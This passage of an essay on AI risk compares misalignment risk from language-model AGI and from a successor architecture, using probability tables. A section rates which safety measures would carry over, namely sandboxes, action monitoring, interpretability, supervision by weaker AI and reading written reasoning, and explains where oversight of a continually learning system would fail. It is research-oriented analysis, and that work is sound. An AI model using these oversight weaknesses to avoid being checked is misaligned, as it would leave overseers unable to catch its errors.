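| Assumption | Risk from LLMs | Risk from a successor | Total | Cut needed in the successor's risk |
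|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first example | 10% | 20% | 14% | More than 30% |
| A successor is far more dangerous | 10% | 50% | 26% | More than 48% |
| Both are equally dangerous | 20% | 20% | 20% | Any cut at all |
| LeCun is right that his systems would be controllable | 10% | 2% | 6.8% | None |

People who think the limits of language models lower misalignment risk have to assume either that whatever replaces them would be no more dangerous, or that people would use the extra time before AGI well. Those who think the limits raise the risk have to assume that an AGI built from language models would keep the features that make today's models relatively safe.

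Byrnes rejects that second assumption. In *Foom & Doom 2* he argues that the danger of brain-like systems is not a reason to try to build AGI from language models instead. If language models did reach AGI, he expects it would be because developers had made them rely much more on RL and let them keep learning during use. Those changes would remove much of the influence of human text and introduce the dangers he sees in a successor. The third row of the table is closest to this view, though Byrnes would use far higher percentages. The heavy use of RL in 2026 has strengthened his point since he wrote it.

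He also thinks that an AGI built from language models would go on to invent the more dangerous kind. The first example leaves this out. Suppose that people who survive the arrival of LLM-based AGI then face a 20% risk from the successor it invents. The risk on that path becomes 10% + 0.9 × 20%, or 28%, and the total becomes

$$0.6\times28\%+0.4\times20\%=24.8\%$$

Ruling out language models would then lower the risk to 20% even without any extra time. The result depends on whether LLM-based AGI would make the next step safer. If it helped people reduce the later risk from 20% to 5%, the total risk would be 16.7%, and ruling out language models would again raise the risk unless the delay helped people reduce it. Byrnes doubts that such systems would be wiser or better at cooperating than people.

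The benefit of delay is also easy to overstate. In the 40% of cases in which a successor would have reached general intelligence first anyway, the limits of language models cause no delay, so the risk stays at 20%. For the total to fall below 14%, the risk in the other 60% of cases has to fall below 10%, half its original level. If safety research reduced the risk by a tenth each year, that would take more than six years; at a twentieth a year, it would take more than 13.

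If companies became convinced that language models were a dead end, they could move their money and chips to the alternatives, which would make the successor arrive sooner. A longer wait would also mean more years in which systems short of AGI could harm people. If those systems carried a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year, seven extra years would add up to about 3.4%, which is nearly a quarter of the original 14%.

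### Safety work that carries over

Extra time helps most if people can spend it on work that will apply to the successor. Greenblatt expects many current methods to carry over directly, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network), control (limiting the harm an AI could do even if it were misaligned), and training on human ratings. Byrnes is much more doubtful. The table gives a rough assessment of how each kind of work would apply to an agent that learned mainly from reward.

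| Safety work | Likely to carry over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes and computer security | Yes | They limit what a system can do, however it thinks |
| Monitoring of actions | Mostly | People can still see what a system does, but may not understand why |
| Interpretability | Partly | Most proposed successors contain neural networks, but with unfamiliar contents |
| Training on human ratings | Disputed | Byrnes thinks it works only as a light adjustment to habits learned from people |
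| Supervision by weaker AI | Disputed | A successor might keep learning things that its supervisor doesn't know |
| Reading written reasoning | Poorly | A successor may not reason in words |

Byrnes illustrates the difficulty of supervision with an AI that has spent six months building a company and has learned a great deal about its customers and products. A weaker AI can't judge one of its decisions in isolation, because the decision depends on everything the first AI has learned since it started. To check even one decision in a thousand, the supervisor would have to repeat much of the work. Spot checks would still be of some use, since human auditors have the same problem with large companies and catch some fraud. But spot checks would provide much less assurance than they do for a model that never changes during use.

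In the first example, suppose that enough safety work carried over to reduce the successor's risk from 20% to 12% by the time it arrived. The total risk would fall from 14% to 10.8%. Ruling out language models would then lower the total risk if the extra time cut the successor's risk by just over a tenth, whereas without the carryover it would have to cut that risk by nearly a third. The more safety work carries over, the less it matters which kind of system comes first. This makes sandboxes and computer security worth working on, since people also need them for the agents they already have.

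### False confidence in a dead end

In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes complained that people often treat doubts about language models as doubts about AI risk. One of his examples is an essay by the writer Venkatesh Rao, which argued that a language model trained on internet text would not become a powerful agent, but that an AI with a robot body might. Rao presented this as a reason not to worry. Byrnes replied that if AI needs robot bodies, somebody will eventually build AI that has them, and the question is what happens then.

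If language models are a dead end, rules based on the belief that they lead to AGI could also be the wrong ones. Byrnes thinks a pause on giant training runs would probably help if language models were the route to AGI. If they are not, a pause could push researchers from scaling up existing methods to looking for new ones, which is the work he considers most dangerous. He also worries about campaigns that target language models specifically, because researchers trying to replace them can present themselves as allies. Many of these researchers already describe their work as a way to make AI more robust or controllable. He thinks they are generally sincere but mistaken about how safe their systems would be.

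The cost of relaxing too early is easy to add to the example. If a widespread belief that AGI was far away led companies and governments to prepare less, the risk might rise from 10% to 15% for language models and from 20% to 25% for a successor. The total would then be

$$0.6\times15\%+0.4\times25\%=19\%$$

That is five points higher than before, although the technology has not changed. Confidence that language models will succeed could also do harm if it led safety researchers to study nothing else. Byrnes estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect a smooth path from language models to superintelligence. He wants some of them to work out goals and testing procedures for a successor to language models now, while that successor still looks irrelevant, because he expects at most two years between its first impressive results and superintelligence.
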